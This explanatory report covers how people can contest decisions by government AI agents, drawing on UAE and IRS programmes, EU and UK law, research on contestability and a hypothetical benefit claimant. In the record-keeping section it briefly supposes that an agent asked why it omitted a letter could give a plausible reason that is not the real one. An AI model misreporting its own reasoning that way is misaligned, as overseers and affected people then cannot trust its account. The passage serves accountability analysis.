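# How the Public Can Contest Decisions Made by Government AI Agents

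## Government AI agents and what there is to contest

A government AI agent is an AI system that a public body lets carry out a task over several steps, such as gathering evidence, deciding or recommending, and acting on the result. Public bodies have used software to sort people for decades. In 2026 some governments began to hand over whole stretches of casework, including reading letters and assembling files, that officials used to do. Much of that work leads to decisions such as whether to audit a company, stop a benefit or pay for a treatment. The people affected are the subjects of these decisions and others who bear the consequences, such as a claimant's children. They may think that a decision is wrong, or that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Lawyers, computer scientists, political theorists and campaigners disagree about how people can press either complaint, and about which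 methods make a public body change what it does.

### From scores to agents

Older systems mostly produce a score. A tax office, for example, scores returns with a statistical model and sends any above a threshold to an inspector, who writes to the taxpayer, reads the reply and decides. The office uses the model once per case, so someone who wants to dispute the model's part has, at least in principle, one score and one threshold to dispute.

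*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that argues for the technology, describes agents as systems that "perceive, reason, and act with minimal human intervention" and can run a process from end to end. Ilves and colleagues expect back-office agents to "decide along KPI targets, escalate only edge cases". KPIs (key performance indicators) are the numbers by which an organisation judges itself, and these targets would guide many decisions that used to depend on a rulebook and an official's judgement. Ilves and colleagues compare the change with the invention of the bureaucratic state in the nineteenth century, and they suggest that governments pay for agents by the transaction or by the outcome. They also promise "full auditability", but the first version of the white paper leaves the governance and regulation of AI out of its scope, so it covers what agents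 could do for an office in far more detail than how a citizen would object.

An agent's objective is what it is set to achieve. It includes the agent's instructions, the weights it gives to different errors, and the payments or targets that shape it. In the US Medicare pilot of AI review before treatment, for example, contractors earn a share of the spending they avert. Developers mostly fix a scoring model's objective when they build the model, but an agent takes much of its objective from written instructions, which an official can rewrite in an afternoon. A bad objective is therefore easier to correct, but also easier to introduce without anyone outside noticing.

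### The Emirati programme

The United Arab Emirates has stated the most ambitious goal. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move within two years to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He added that the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they put the new standards into practice. He wrote on X that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

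In May, the cabinet told every ministry and federal entity to form a team under its own minister or head, with members from its own leadership. The teams must set targets and choose the indicators for evaluating the change. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* sets out the decision, which also put services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public into the first phase.

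The government then launched its first four agents at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes one that supports procurement teams, one that finds information for staff who deal with the public, one that helps technical teams run IT services, and one that works on tax audits. The tax agent is meant to improve data checking, compliance, the speed of audits and the quality of their outcomes. It is unclear from the description whether this agent picks the companies to audit or only checks figures after an auditor has picked them, a difference that matters a great deal to companies.

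At an August workshop for more than 100 federal officials, Huda Al Hashimi, one of the officials behind the project, described its principle as "Human leads, AI enables", the news agency ANI reported in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). This softer wording is hard to reconcile with April's promise of autonomous decision-making. The four agents launched so far fit the August wording better, since the government presents them mainly as help for staff.

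On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy. Besides the 50 per cent, it includes training 80,000 federal employees, cutting the time that government operations take by at least half, and improving the "quality and accuracy" of outputs by 90 per cent, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge*. The cabinet also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will build and run agents, and reviewed the plan for Mira, an assistant that will open to everyone who uses government services in March 2027. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that seventeen partners had joined the platform by 27 November.

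All of this comes from official statements or press reports of them, which are good evidence of what the government intends but weak evidence of what the agents do. They do show that each ministry's own team picks the targets, under a minister whose performance review depends partly on speed of adoption. The 90 per cent target, the only published one that concerns mistakes, treats all mistakes alike. A tax agent can wrongly pursue an honest shopkeeper or miss a dishonest one, and a general promise of accuracy does not settle which mistake is worse.

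### The American tax pilot

The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a more modest plan. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) reports on a pilot that Jim Clifford, who directs the agency's work on return integrity, described at a conference on 13 November 2026. The agency already uses machine-learning models to find anomalous tax returns, which it groups and compares with other data to judge the risk of identity theft or fraud. An AI agent then organises the correspondence with the taxpayer, reads and summarises the pages the taxpayer sends back, "builds a case" in Clifford's phrase, and passes the file to an employee for a decision. Clifford said that a person will always make the judgement. He had no timeline for deployment, but he expects the tool to spread to other parts of the agency if it works.

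Government has clear reasons to want AI agents. Clifford said that fraudsters try roughly a billion times a month to get taxpayer information, and his staff can read only a limited number of letters.

Having a human make the decision is a real difference from the autonomy that the Emirati government announced in April, but it is a limited safeguard because the employee can only judge what is in the file. Kerry Thornhill gives a hypothetical example in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026). The IRS holds a woman's return for an identity check. She writes back that she has changed address and encloses her new lease, a letter from her employer and a recent utility bill. The agent's summary amounts to "address documents provided". The employee, who has a queue to get through, reads the summary and keeps the hold in place. If the summary left out the employer's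 letter, the woman has no way to find out and may not know to ask.

Nobody has shown that this has happened to a real taxpayer, and it is unclear whether the pilot has been used on a live case. Thornhill does establish that the public account leaves out whether the employee gets the original pages, whether the agency keeps the summaries and a record of the tool's version, whether it tells taxpayers that a tool read their reply, and how anyone would catch an omission.

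Taxpayers also can't count on being able to look up the tool. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 of them were either too sensitive to report publicly or research and development work exempt from the reporting rules. GAO found that even the IRS's internal inventory was incomplete. The agency already uses AI to help select whom to audit.

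### One claimant, four layers

Carol Hayes, an invented claimant, works shifts as a home carer and gets a housing benefit that falls as her earnings rise. Every month the benefit office's agent compares her wages in payroll records with what she has declared and gives the gap a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is above 70, the agent writes to her and asks for documents. If her reply does not bring the score down to 70 or below, the agent suspends the payment, and an official looks at the case some weeks later.

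In March, Carol's employer pays her February wages late, so two months' pay arrives at once. The agent scores her at 82. She sends in her payslips and a letter from her employer explaining the delay. The agent's summary includes the payslips but leaves out the letter. Her score drops only to 74, and her rent money stops.

Carol can contest the decision because she earned no more than usual and the agent missed the letter that proves it. If she wins, the office pays her what it owes. A colleague whose wages came late from the same employer stays suspended until he brings his own challenge.

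Suppose the agent had read the letter and suspended her anyway, because the office counts wages in the month they arrive. Her file would then contain no mistake, and she would be contesting the rule itself. She might argue that wages should count for the month in which she earned them, or that a threshold of 70 is too low. A threshold of 85 would have prevented her suspension, but it would also have let through some people with real undeclared earnings, so the office will not simply agree to raise it.

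The rule reflects the objective the office has given the agent. Suppose the office tells the agent to reduce overpayments, treats a missed overpayment as five times as bad as a wrongly stopped claim, and reports the money it recovers to its ministry each quarter. The office sets the threshold according to those priorities. Carol, or a tenants' group on her behalf, could argue that a wrongly stopped claim should count as the worse error, since it can end in eviction and an overpayment can usually be put right later. The office could reply that overpayments leave it less money for other claimants. Checking payslips won't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose loss matters more, and many people besides Carol have a stake in it.

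Finally, people can contest the choice to use an agent at all. Someone could accept the aim of reducing overpayments and still believe that software should not cut off a person's money for rent. The office might keep the agent for collecting documents and return decisions about suspensions to caseworkers, or it might stop using the agent altogether.

People can therefore contest four layers: the decision, the rule or threshold, the objective, and the use of the agent. Winning on one may not change the next. Carol can get her money back while the threshold stays at 70. If the office raises the threshold but its ministry still judges it on money recovered, the office has a strong incentive to find the savings elsewhere.

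The real programmes have the same layers. In the tax pilot, a letter that a summary leaves out is a problem with the decision, and the cut-off above which the older models flag a return is part of the rule. The phrase "build a case" may be part of the objective. An agent told to build a case could produce a different file from the same documents than an agent told to find out whether the taxpayer's explanation holds up. Clifford may have meant nothing by the phrase, and he did not describe the tool's actual instructions. In the Emirates, the cabinet settled the use of agents before the other layers. It committed half of government to them before the ministries had worked out which agents they wanted, and a minister whose assessment depends on fast adoption has little reason to reopen the question.

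### What counts as contestation

Contestation means challenging a decision, a rule, an objective or the use of the agent itself, and demanding that the authority justify or change it. Contestability is the property of a system and its institutions that makes contestation possible and effective. People often use the same name for several related ideas.

An explanation tells Carol why her payment stopped. She may need one to object, but she can have a clear explanation and still have no way to contest the decision.

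Recourse is advice on what to change in order to get a different result. Computer scientists have studied it extensively, typically with loans, where an applicant might be told that the model will approve her if she pays off a certain debt and applies again. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, in which a person trusts that the decision was correct and changes her circumstances to suit it, from contestation, in which she denies that it was correct. Carol's recourse might be to get her employer to pay her on the same day each month. That would probably restore her benefit, but she would be conceding that the decision was correct and taking responsibility for fixing a problem she did not cause.

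*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) places most efforts to involve the public in AI no higher than the informing and consulting rungs of Arnstein's ladder, a scale of how much power participation gives citizens. In a consultation, the authority asks people what they think but is free to ignore their answers.

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define contestability. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses a deliberately narrow definition, which covers only an individual layperson seeking to change an unfavourable decision she has already received. Experts may help her, and her evidence needs to show only a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. The paper treats whether anyone should have deployed the system as a separate question of justification, although broader accounts count much of that question as contestability.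 The narrow definition is practical because a designer can use it to work out what information Carol must receive. But it completely excludes her complaint about the agent's objective, so the broad definition is more useful for examining how the public can challenge what an agent is for.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) connects the two. It describes contestation as "a credible second look", with a clear channel for the challenge, an impartial reconsideration within a set time, and an explanation and remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. These requirements concern the single case, but the paper adds that contestation should also feed back into rule-making, so that what an office learns from Carol's challenge would reach her colleague too. Whether offices do learn in this way is an important empirical question.

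### Duties, rights and a yardstick

Suppose the benefit office has a written policy of telling claimants when an agent has handled their case, but forgets to tell Carol. Whether she can do anything about it depends on whether the policy creates only an agency duty or also an affected-person right. Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish the two: officials answer to their superiors for an agency duty, while the affected person can invoke a right herself. North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but it also declares that it creates no enforceable right, so residents cannot use it to claim the notice that agencies owe them.

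Such protections can also disappear fairly quickly. The US federal government has required its agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice, the chance to opt out, human review and appeal. Its April 2025 replacement kept the inventories, appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out, according to Gaikwad and colleagues. Appeal is less useful without notice, because a person who does not know that an agent summarised her reply is unlikely to ask what the summary missed.

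Their evidence is a close reading of 49 documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. It covers what the rules provide, not how claimants fare, and North Carolina's July 2026 roadmap does assign owners and dates to the missing protections. Still, the distinction applies whenever an official makes a promise about AI. Clifford's assurance that people will do the judging, as reported, describes how the IRS intends to operate, but does not by itself give a taxpayer anything to invoke.

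Gaikwad and colleagues propose four questions for testing a policy document before anyone can observe results: who is affected, what harm the authority tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the power to correct it. Comparing ways to contest an agent requires asking more, because the aim is leverage, the ability to make a public body change something it would otherwise have left as it was. This report uses five questions for that comparison.

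1. Who can start the challenge? It may be only the person named in the decision, or also a tenants' group, a court, or any member of the public.
2. What information do they get? Carol needs to know that an agent was involved and what it left out of her file. Someone who disputes the objective needs the instructions, the error weights and the targets.
3. Which of the four layers does it reach: the decision, the rule, the objective or the use of the agent?
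4. Must the authority respond or change course? A duty to reply is worth having, but an office can reply politely and carry on.
5. Does the agent's action stop in the meantime? If Carol wins in October and her landlord evicted her in June, the win is worth much less.

The public account of the tax pilot leaves most of these questions unanswered. The taxpayer can presumably challenge the decision in her own case. Thornhill notes that the IRS's Taxpayer Bill of Rights includes a right to provide documents in response to an agency action and have the agency consider them promptly and fairly, but had not checked whether an identity hold counts as such an action. That right concerns the decision, and the public account includes no way to question the agent's instructions. It also doesn't indicate whether a hold lifts while a dispute is open.

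People who work on these problems favor different approaches. Some would start with individual appeals, giving Carol and everyone else affected the right to have a decision reviewed and corrected. Supporters of algorithm registers, public lists that describe the algorithms a government uses, answer that people can't challenge a system they have never heard of. Advocates of opinion mapping would have the public set the aims online, by collecting short statements and votes on them, then grouping participants by how they voted. Others put more trust in a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which learns about an issue and deliberates before making recommendations. Still others think a public body gives up an objective only when a court, a legislature or a campaign forces it to.

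## The view that each affected person needs a right to appeal

Supporters of individual appeals would give people like Carol Hayes a right to appeal before attempting anything more ambitious. Unlike the office, Carol knows why two months' wages arrived at once, and she has the strongest reason to get the mistake fixed. A right to appeal lets her start the process herself, without waiting for a journalist or politician to take an interest, and requires the office to answer her.

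### The case from due process

Lawyers call the principle due process. Before a government takes something important from a person, or soon afterwards, it must tell her why and hear her side. The US Constitution guarantees this. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off payments, because someone with no other income can't wait for one. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let officials stop disability payments before a hearing, and told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how far another safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what that safeguard would cost the government. Carol would have a decent argument in the US, because she could lose her home and an official could have prevented the error by reading one letter.

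*Technological Due Process* (2008), by the law professor Danielle Citron, argued that software had blurred the line between making rules and applying them. American agencies make rules in public, after inviting comments, and then apply them in proceedings where each person can object. Programmers who translate a policy into code often change it by accident, and the altered policy then decides thousands of cases without having gone through either procedure. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision in an audit trail, hearing officers to explain how far they had relied on the computer, and agencies to open their code to inspection, because she did not think hearings alone would fix the problem. Her worry applies at least as well to agents, since an official who edits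 an agent's instructions may be making a rule without realizing it.

A "right to contest" can mean many things. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for an American version in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) and sorted the possible designs along two dimensions. One runs from standards, which require something like a fair opportunity and leave the details open, to rules, which fix steps and deadlines. The other runs from procedure alone to procedure backed by a substantive right, in which the law also defines what counts as a wrong decision.

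The choice matters a lot to Carol. Under a procedural standard, the office must give her a meaningful chance to object, but it largely decides what counts as meaningful. A procedural rule might require an official to reply within ten working days and keep the rent payments going until then. Under either, the official could reply on time and simply confirm that the office counts wages in the month they arrive. An appeal can usually challenge the office's way of counting wages only if a higher law provides grounds. If the law also stated that late pay is not extra income, Carol could win on that ground, and the office would struggle to defend its practice against the next claimant.

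The most practical advice for governments came from a two-day workshop in January 2024, which the computer scientist Susan Landau and colleagues organised for officials, technologists, litigators and researchers. They published a full report, *Challenging the Machine* (2024), and summarised its main recommendations in a Lawfare article of the same name. One participant, a woman with severe physical disabilities, described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's Medicaid agency, which provides public health insurance, after it automated its assessment of how much help people needed.

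Several of the 17 recommendations address problems like hers. If the law grants a benefit for "medical necessity", an applicant must be free to prove necessity with evidence that the software doesn't consider. Agencies should test the appeal process on realistic cases before launch, and their contracts should stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. The organisers also wrote in Lawfare that some AI techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and that agencies shouldn't use those techniques to make decisions about individuals. That last recommendation goes beyond appeals, because it could rule out an agent before it decides any cases.

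### What the law grants in late 2026

The best-known right is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases where a law authorises the automation. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A benefit office would normally rely on the exception for laws, which requires only that the law contain suitable safeguards. Carol's right to contest would therefore depend on how well her legislature had drafted that law.

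Article 22 also does not cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. The Dutch data protection authority applied this to government risk scoring in advice published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate. An agency does not need a specific law to select cases with software, provided that it has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand and that an official then judges whether the person should face consequences. If the computer alone decides on the consequences, the agency needs a specific legal basis. The official must also understand how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. In a reply to members of parliament, published in the official gazette Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government quoted further guidance from European privacy regulators. Under that guidance, the official must have the authority and competence to change the decision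 and must consider all the relevant data, so an official who reads only an agent's summary would seem to fall short.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened the right. In the SCHUFA case (December 2023), the court held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A claimant could try the same argument against an agent whose recommendations officials nearly always follow. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025) concerned a customer whom a phone company had refused a contract. The court held that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula is not enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court assess that claim. This ruling could help Carol find out that the office counts wages in the month they arrive,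 but it would not give her a way to change that.

Regulators can enforce Article 22 on a large scale. The Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without a human decision, and because Uber had told drivers too little about this. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, called it the second-largest penalty in the history of European privacy law. The case began with complaints that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted for 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

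Uber has stopped the practice, so a right held by individuals changed how the system worked for everyone. But an organisation had to gather the complaints and a regulator had to act on them. The events took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber is still appealing. Uber is also a company, and a government would be harder to challenge this way if a law authorised its automation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but the article gives her no right to have the decision changed. Much tax work falls outside the high-risk list, so a company that an AI tax agent selects for audit may not even have a right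 to an explanation.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use and August 2028 for those in regulated products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so an office could argue that it has nothing to explain until December 2027. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 to bring their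 high-risk systems into line with the Act's other requirements, under the proposal described in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by machine, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell the person about the decision, let her make her case, and give her a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused", with gaps that will leave some people without redress. It recommends a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator.

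In the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process is still the strongest legal basis for an appeal. The federal memorandum of April 2025 directs agencies to offer human review and appeal, where appropriate, for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. An agency could argue that an agent that only assembles a file for an employee does not meet that definition. The memorandum also gives claimants much less to rely on than a statute would, because it is an instruction to agencies.

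All of these rights concern the decision, though constitutional claims can also challenge the procedure that produced it. None of these laws requires an office to defend how it weighs different errors, or the target it reports to its ministry, when a single claimant appeals.

### Designing systems that people can challenge

Some researchers think the problem starts long before the appeal. Marco Almada, a legal scholar, argued in 2019 that a right to human intervention means little if the system is designed so that nobody can usefully intervene. He therefore read the GDPR as calling for contestability by design, with opportunities to intervene from the first plans onwards. In Carol's case, a designer could have asked tenants or home carers how they were paid before anyone wrote the rule about months.

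Kars Alfrink and colleagues turned this idea into a framework in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), based on a review of the literature. The framework lists five features for the system: safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that let people influence a decision, explanations, a channel for requesting human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. It also lists six practices for the organisation: setting up protections before development starts, checking quality during development, checking it again after deployment, planning for risks, submitting to third-party oversight, and taking an "agonistic" approach, in which developers treat disagreement about the system as normal and useful.

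This framework goes further than a legal right to appeal. Tenants who take part in development can question the threshold and even the objective, and outside scrutiny does not depend on one person's grievance. Its weakness is that most of it is voluntary, so an office can adopt it and later drop it. Alfrink and colleagues later examined how public bodies might apply the framework and found limits in money, organisation and civil servants' capacity. The framework also came from theory, without evidence from the people who would contest decisions.

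### What people would want if the letter came

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) conducted interviews at Delft University of Technology with 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Seven had low knowledge of AI, seven medium and seven high. The interview scenario was based on a model that Amsterdam proposed in 2019. After a neighbour or platform reported an address, the model would estimate how likely it was that the owner was renting it out illegally, and officials would then decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed the data collection, and the city had still not deployed the model by January 2024.

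Each participant received a mock letter from their own city. It accused them of illegal letting, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then saw an information sheet, adapted from Amsterdam's public register, with a type of explanation AI researchers often recommend: a list of the features that had raised the risk, such as "street code +3.87" and "anonymous reporter +2.5".

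All the participants wanted to know why the city had flagged them, and the list did not tell them. One asked whether the city was accusing him of breaking the law or only reporting a probability, then said, "Don't give me these numbers." People with little knowledge of AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked, because they couldn't see how to use the information. Only participants with experience of AI fairness wanted to question things like the model's development. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes explanations of AI as generally too technical for lay people, limited to the model's inner workings, and unconnected to anything a person could do.

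The participants generally preferred a human reviewer who would listen, and many wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. They also thought it unfair that an innocent person should have to prove her innocence because a model had made a mistake, and a few wanted compensation for time spent on an appeal. One thought city employees should contest the model's output before sending anyone a letter.

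Participants wanted to sort out their own case first and thought that challenging the system itself was more feasible as a group. One said he would not try to discredit the AI if he were the only person he knew with such a letter, but that recipients acting together might. Others expected to need media attention and political pressure. Although the study was about appeals, participants looked to other methods when they wanted to change more than their own result.

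The study is small, and none of its participants had actually received such a letter. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, which few benefit claimants are likely to have. A few admitted that they would not have read the information sheet outside an interview, and some raised concerns about the system only because they had read it. Yurrita and colleagues probably saw more interest in contesting the model than a city would.

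### What evidence should overturn a decision

If explanations of the usual kind don't help, what would? Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König give a formal answer in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They begin with a fact that the office wants to know but can't observe. In Carol's case, let *y* = 1 if she has undeclared earnings and *y* = 0 if she doesn't. They define three decisions, each of which is either 1 (act against her) or 0 (leave her alone):

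- The *normatively correct* decision equals *y*. The office acts against exactly those people who have undeclared earnings.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is 1 if *p*(*x*) > *τ*. Here *x* stands for her true data, *p*(*x*) for the real probability that someone with those data has undeclared earnings, and *τ* for the threshold.
- The *actual* decision is 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the model's estimate of that probability and *x̃* is the data in the office's files.

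Carol can contest the actual decision if it differs from either of the others. The notation shows where errors can occur: the model may estimate badly, the files may be wrong, or accurate data may omit something decisive. Each type of error requires a different kind of evidence.

The simplest ground for appeal is wrong data. If the payroll record lists another woman's wages under Carol's name, and the model would clear her with the right figures, the office should reverse its decision. To find this out, she has to see her data and be able to rerun the model with corrected values. She can also appeal with evidence from outside the data, such as her employer's letter, since the model has no input for "the employer paid late". Outside evidence is the stronger ground because it bears on whether she really has undeclared earnings.

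*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when models that are equally accurate overall disagree about particular people. Developers can usually train many such models, and the disagreement sometimes comes from a choice as arbitrary as a random starting number. Suppose an office trains 20 of them, and 13 would flag Carol while 7 would clear her. If she should be flagged, 7 of the models are wrong, and if she should be cleared, 13 are wrong. A model picked from this set at random therefore has at least an estimated 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her. This assumes that her data are accurate and that the office has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. An office that knew about the split could hardly justify stopping her rent money based on the model's output alone, even though the split doesn't prove that she is innocent.

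Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that several popular explanation methods give a person much weaker evidence than this. For example, one method might show that Carol's risk score would fall if the gap in her declared wages were larger. This absurd result would suggest that the model is wrong about somebody in roughly her position, but the model could still be right about her. They argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to the stronger evidence, but this is an ambitious reading of a brief text. Offices could also object to the cost of training extra models and answering every submission.

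The most common way to explain a decision is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change in the facts that would have led to a different result. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Alice Huang and Thomas Grote find that it often fails to reveal errors. In one example, a bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. She will spot the mistake if the explanation happens to mention the ratio, but not if it only mentions that a larger deposit would have helped. The bank would do better to show her the data and ask whether they are correct.

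Discrimination is harder to detect. A model that rejects an applicant might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone looking for discrimination therefore has to test combinations of features, and the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added feature. Even if each feature has only one alternative value, three suspect features produce seven combinations to test, and ten produce 1,023. The institution also usually chooses which explanation to give, and it has little reason to choose one that would embarrass it.

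Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the field and the system. The limit is meant to stop anyone from reconstructing the model or extracting other people's data. They concede that the scheme would be expensive and that well-off people might use what they learn to game the system. Critics of the right to explanation see the same problems as reasons to have independent institutions check systems instead. That might well catch more errors per pound spent, but Huang and Grote's main reply is that it would leave Carol unable to do anything about her own case.

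Both papers take the threshold, *τ*, as given. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a person might reasonably think *τ* is too low or the whole aim mistaken, but they set those complaints aside to define the others precisely. An appeal in their framework therefore can't challenge the office's priorities. Both papers also deal with scoring models, which have a fixed list of inputs to vary, whereas an agent that reads letters does not. To find out what such an agent would have done with one more document, someone has to run the case again, which is possible only if the office has kept the case file.

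### The record an agent must keep

Suppose Carol appeals in April. The official who opens her file finds a score of 74, a two-line summary and the word "suspended". He can't tell whether the agent read the employer's letter, so he either asks her to send everything again or trusts the summary. Thornhill's note on the American tax pilot in Contestability ends by asking what an institution must keep if a person's answer reaches the decider only as a summary. For Carol, a useful record would look something like this:

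| Part of the record | Entry in Carol's file | What she can argue from it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact text in force in March: count wages in the month they arrive, suspend above 70 | The rule treats late pay as extra earnings |
| Sources consulted | Payroll data for February and March, her declaration, her payslips | Two months' pay arrived at once |
| Evidence set aside | One letter from her employer, received but absent from the summary | The agent never weighed the document that explains the gap |
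| Actions | Scored 82, wrote to her, rescored 74, suspended payment, each with a date and time | Her money stopped before any official looked |
| Human sign-off | An official with power to restore payment reviewed the case three weeks later and opened only the summary | Nobody with authority has considered her full reply |

The evidence set aside is the hardest part to record, because an agent that overlooked a letter can't be relied on to list it. The office therefore needs a separate inventory of every document that arrives, which ordinary software can make before the agent opens anything. A reviewer can then compare the inventory with the documents used in the summary. Asking the agent afterwards why it left the letter out would be a poor substitute, because it could give a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

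The office should also keep the original documents and record which version of the agent handled them. Officials may rewrite the instructions, or a supplier may replace the underlying model, so the agent running in April may differ from the one that suspended Carol in March. With the old version and the originals, the reviewer can rerun the case with the letter included. Agents don't always give the same answer twice, so he should do this several times. If the score falls below 70 in nearly every run, the missing letter is probably why Carol lost her rent money.

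A sign-off should record who the official was and what they opened. Otherwise the office can't show that someone with the power to change the decision considered all the relevant data, which is the test European privacy regulators set. Carol is unlikely to read a log, so she needs a page in plain language and an adviser who can get the rest without the supplier withholding it as a trade secret.

Even this record includes the threshold of 70 but not the reasons for it. The documents that set out the office's error weights and recovery targets concern every claimant, so they would not normally be in anyone's personal file. With a perfect record of her case, Carol could show that the agent ignored her letter, but she would still learn very little about what the office had set the agent to achieve.

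### Rights that people don't know they have

A right to appeal is useful only to people who know about it. In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority published a survey of 1,480 residents that the research firm Invior had carried out a year earlier. The trade publication PPC Land reported that 37 per cent did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions. Other privacy rights were much better known, with 89 per cent aware that they could ask what an organisation does with their data and 81 per cent aware that they could have data corrected or deleted. The survey also included an invented right "not to be treated by a computer", which 37 per cent believed was real.

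In the survey, 19 per cent of respondents also said that an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about them without being able to explain why. Of these, 44 per cent complained to the organisation, 5 per cent went to the regulator and 39 per cent did not complain. Among those who did not complain, 31 per cent did not know that they could, 27 per cent did not know where or how, and 18 per cent saw no point.

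The question covered unexplained decisions in general, whether or not they were automated, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people respond to AI. Invior also drew its sample from an online panel, and only 15 per cent of those invited completed the questionnaire. People who volunteer for a survey about algorithms probably know more about their rights than those who ignore it, so true awareness is probably lower.

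Better publicity would help some people, but many don't know that there is anything to appeal. The survey described someone who had waited years for social housing without being invited to a viewing, while others in the same position were invited. Only 36 per cent of respondents thought an algorithm had probably played a part. The scenario was based on the case of a man named Jason, who missed out on viewings because software miscalculated his income and excluded him at the first stage of selection. Nobody sent him a decision he could contest, and he discovered the error only because he asked to see his data.

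## The view that public records come first: algorithm registers

Supporters of algorithm registers would start with people like Jason, who could not appeal against software he did not know was excluding him. With a register, the government publishes what software it uses, so people can look it up without first getting a rejection letter or happening to suspect something.

The Dutch interior ministry justifies its national algorithm register by arguing that citizens and organisations can better control a government that shows what it does (quoted in De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026, *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*). The ministry also wants journalists, regulators and citizens' advocates to read the register. Supporters expect publication to discipline agencies too, because an official who has to describe a system in public must first find out what it does, who is responsible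 for it and which law allows it.

If the benefit office used a register to publish how its agent treats wages, Carol Hayes's tenants' group could see that the agent counts wages in the month they arrive. The group could then object for everyone with an unreliable employer before any of its members lost their rent money, which Hayes couldn't do through an appeal.

### From eight entries to thousands

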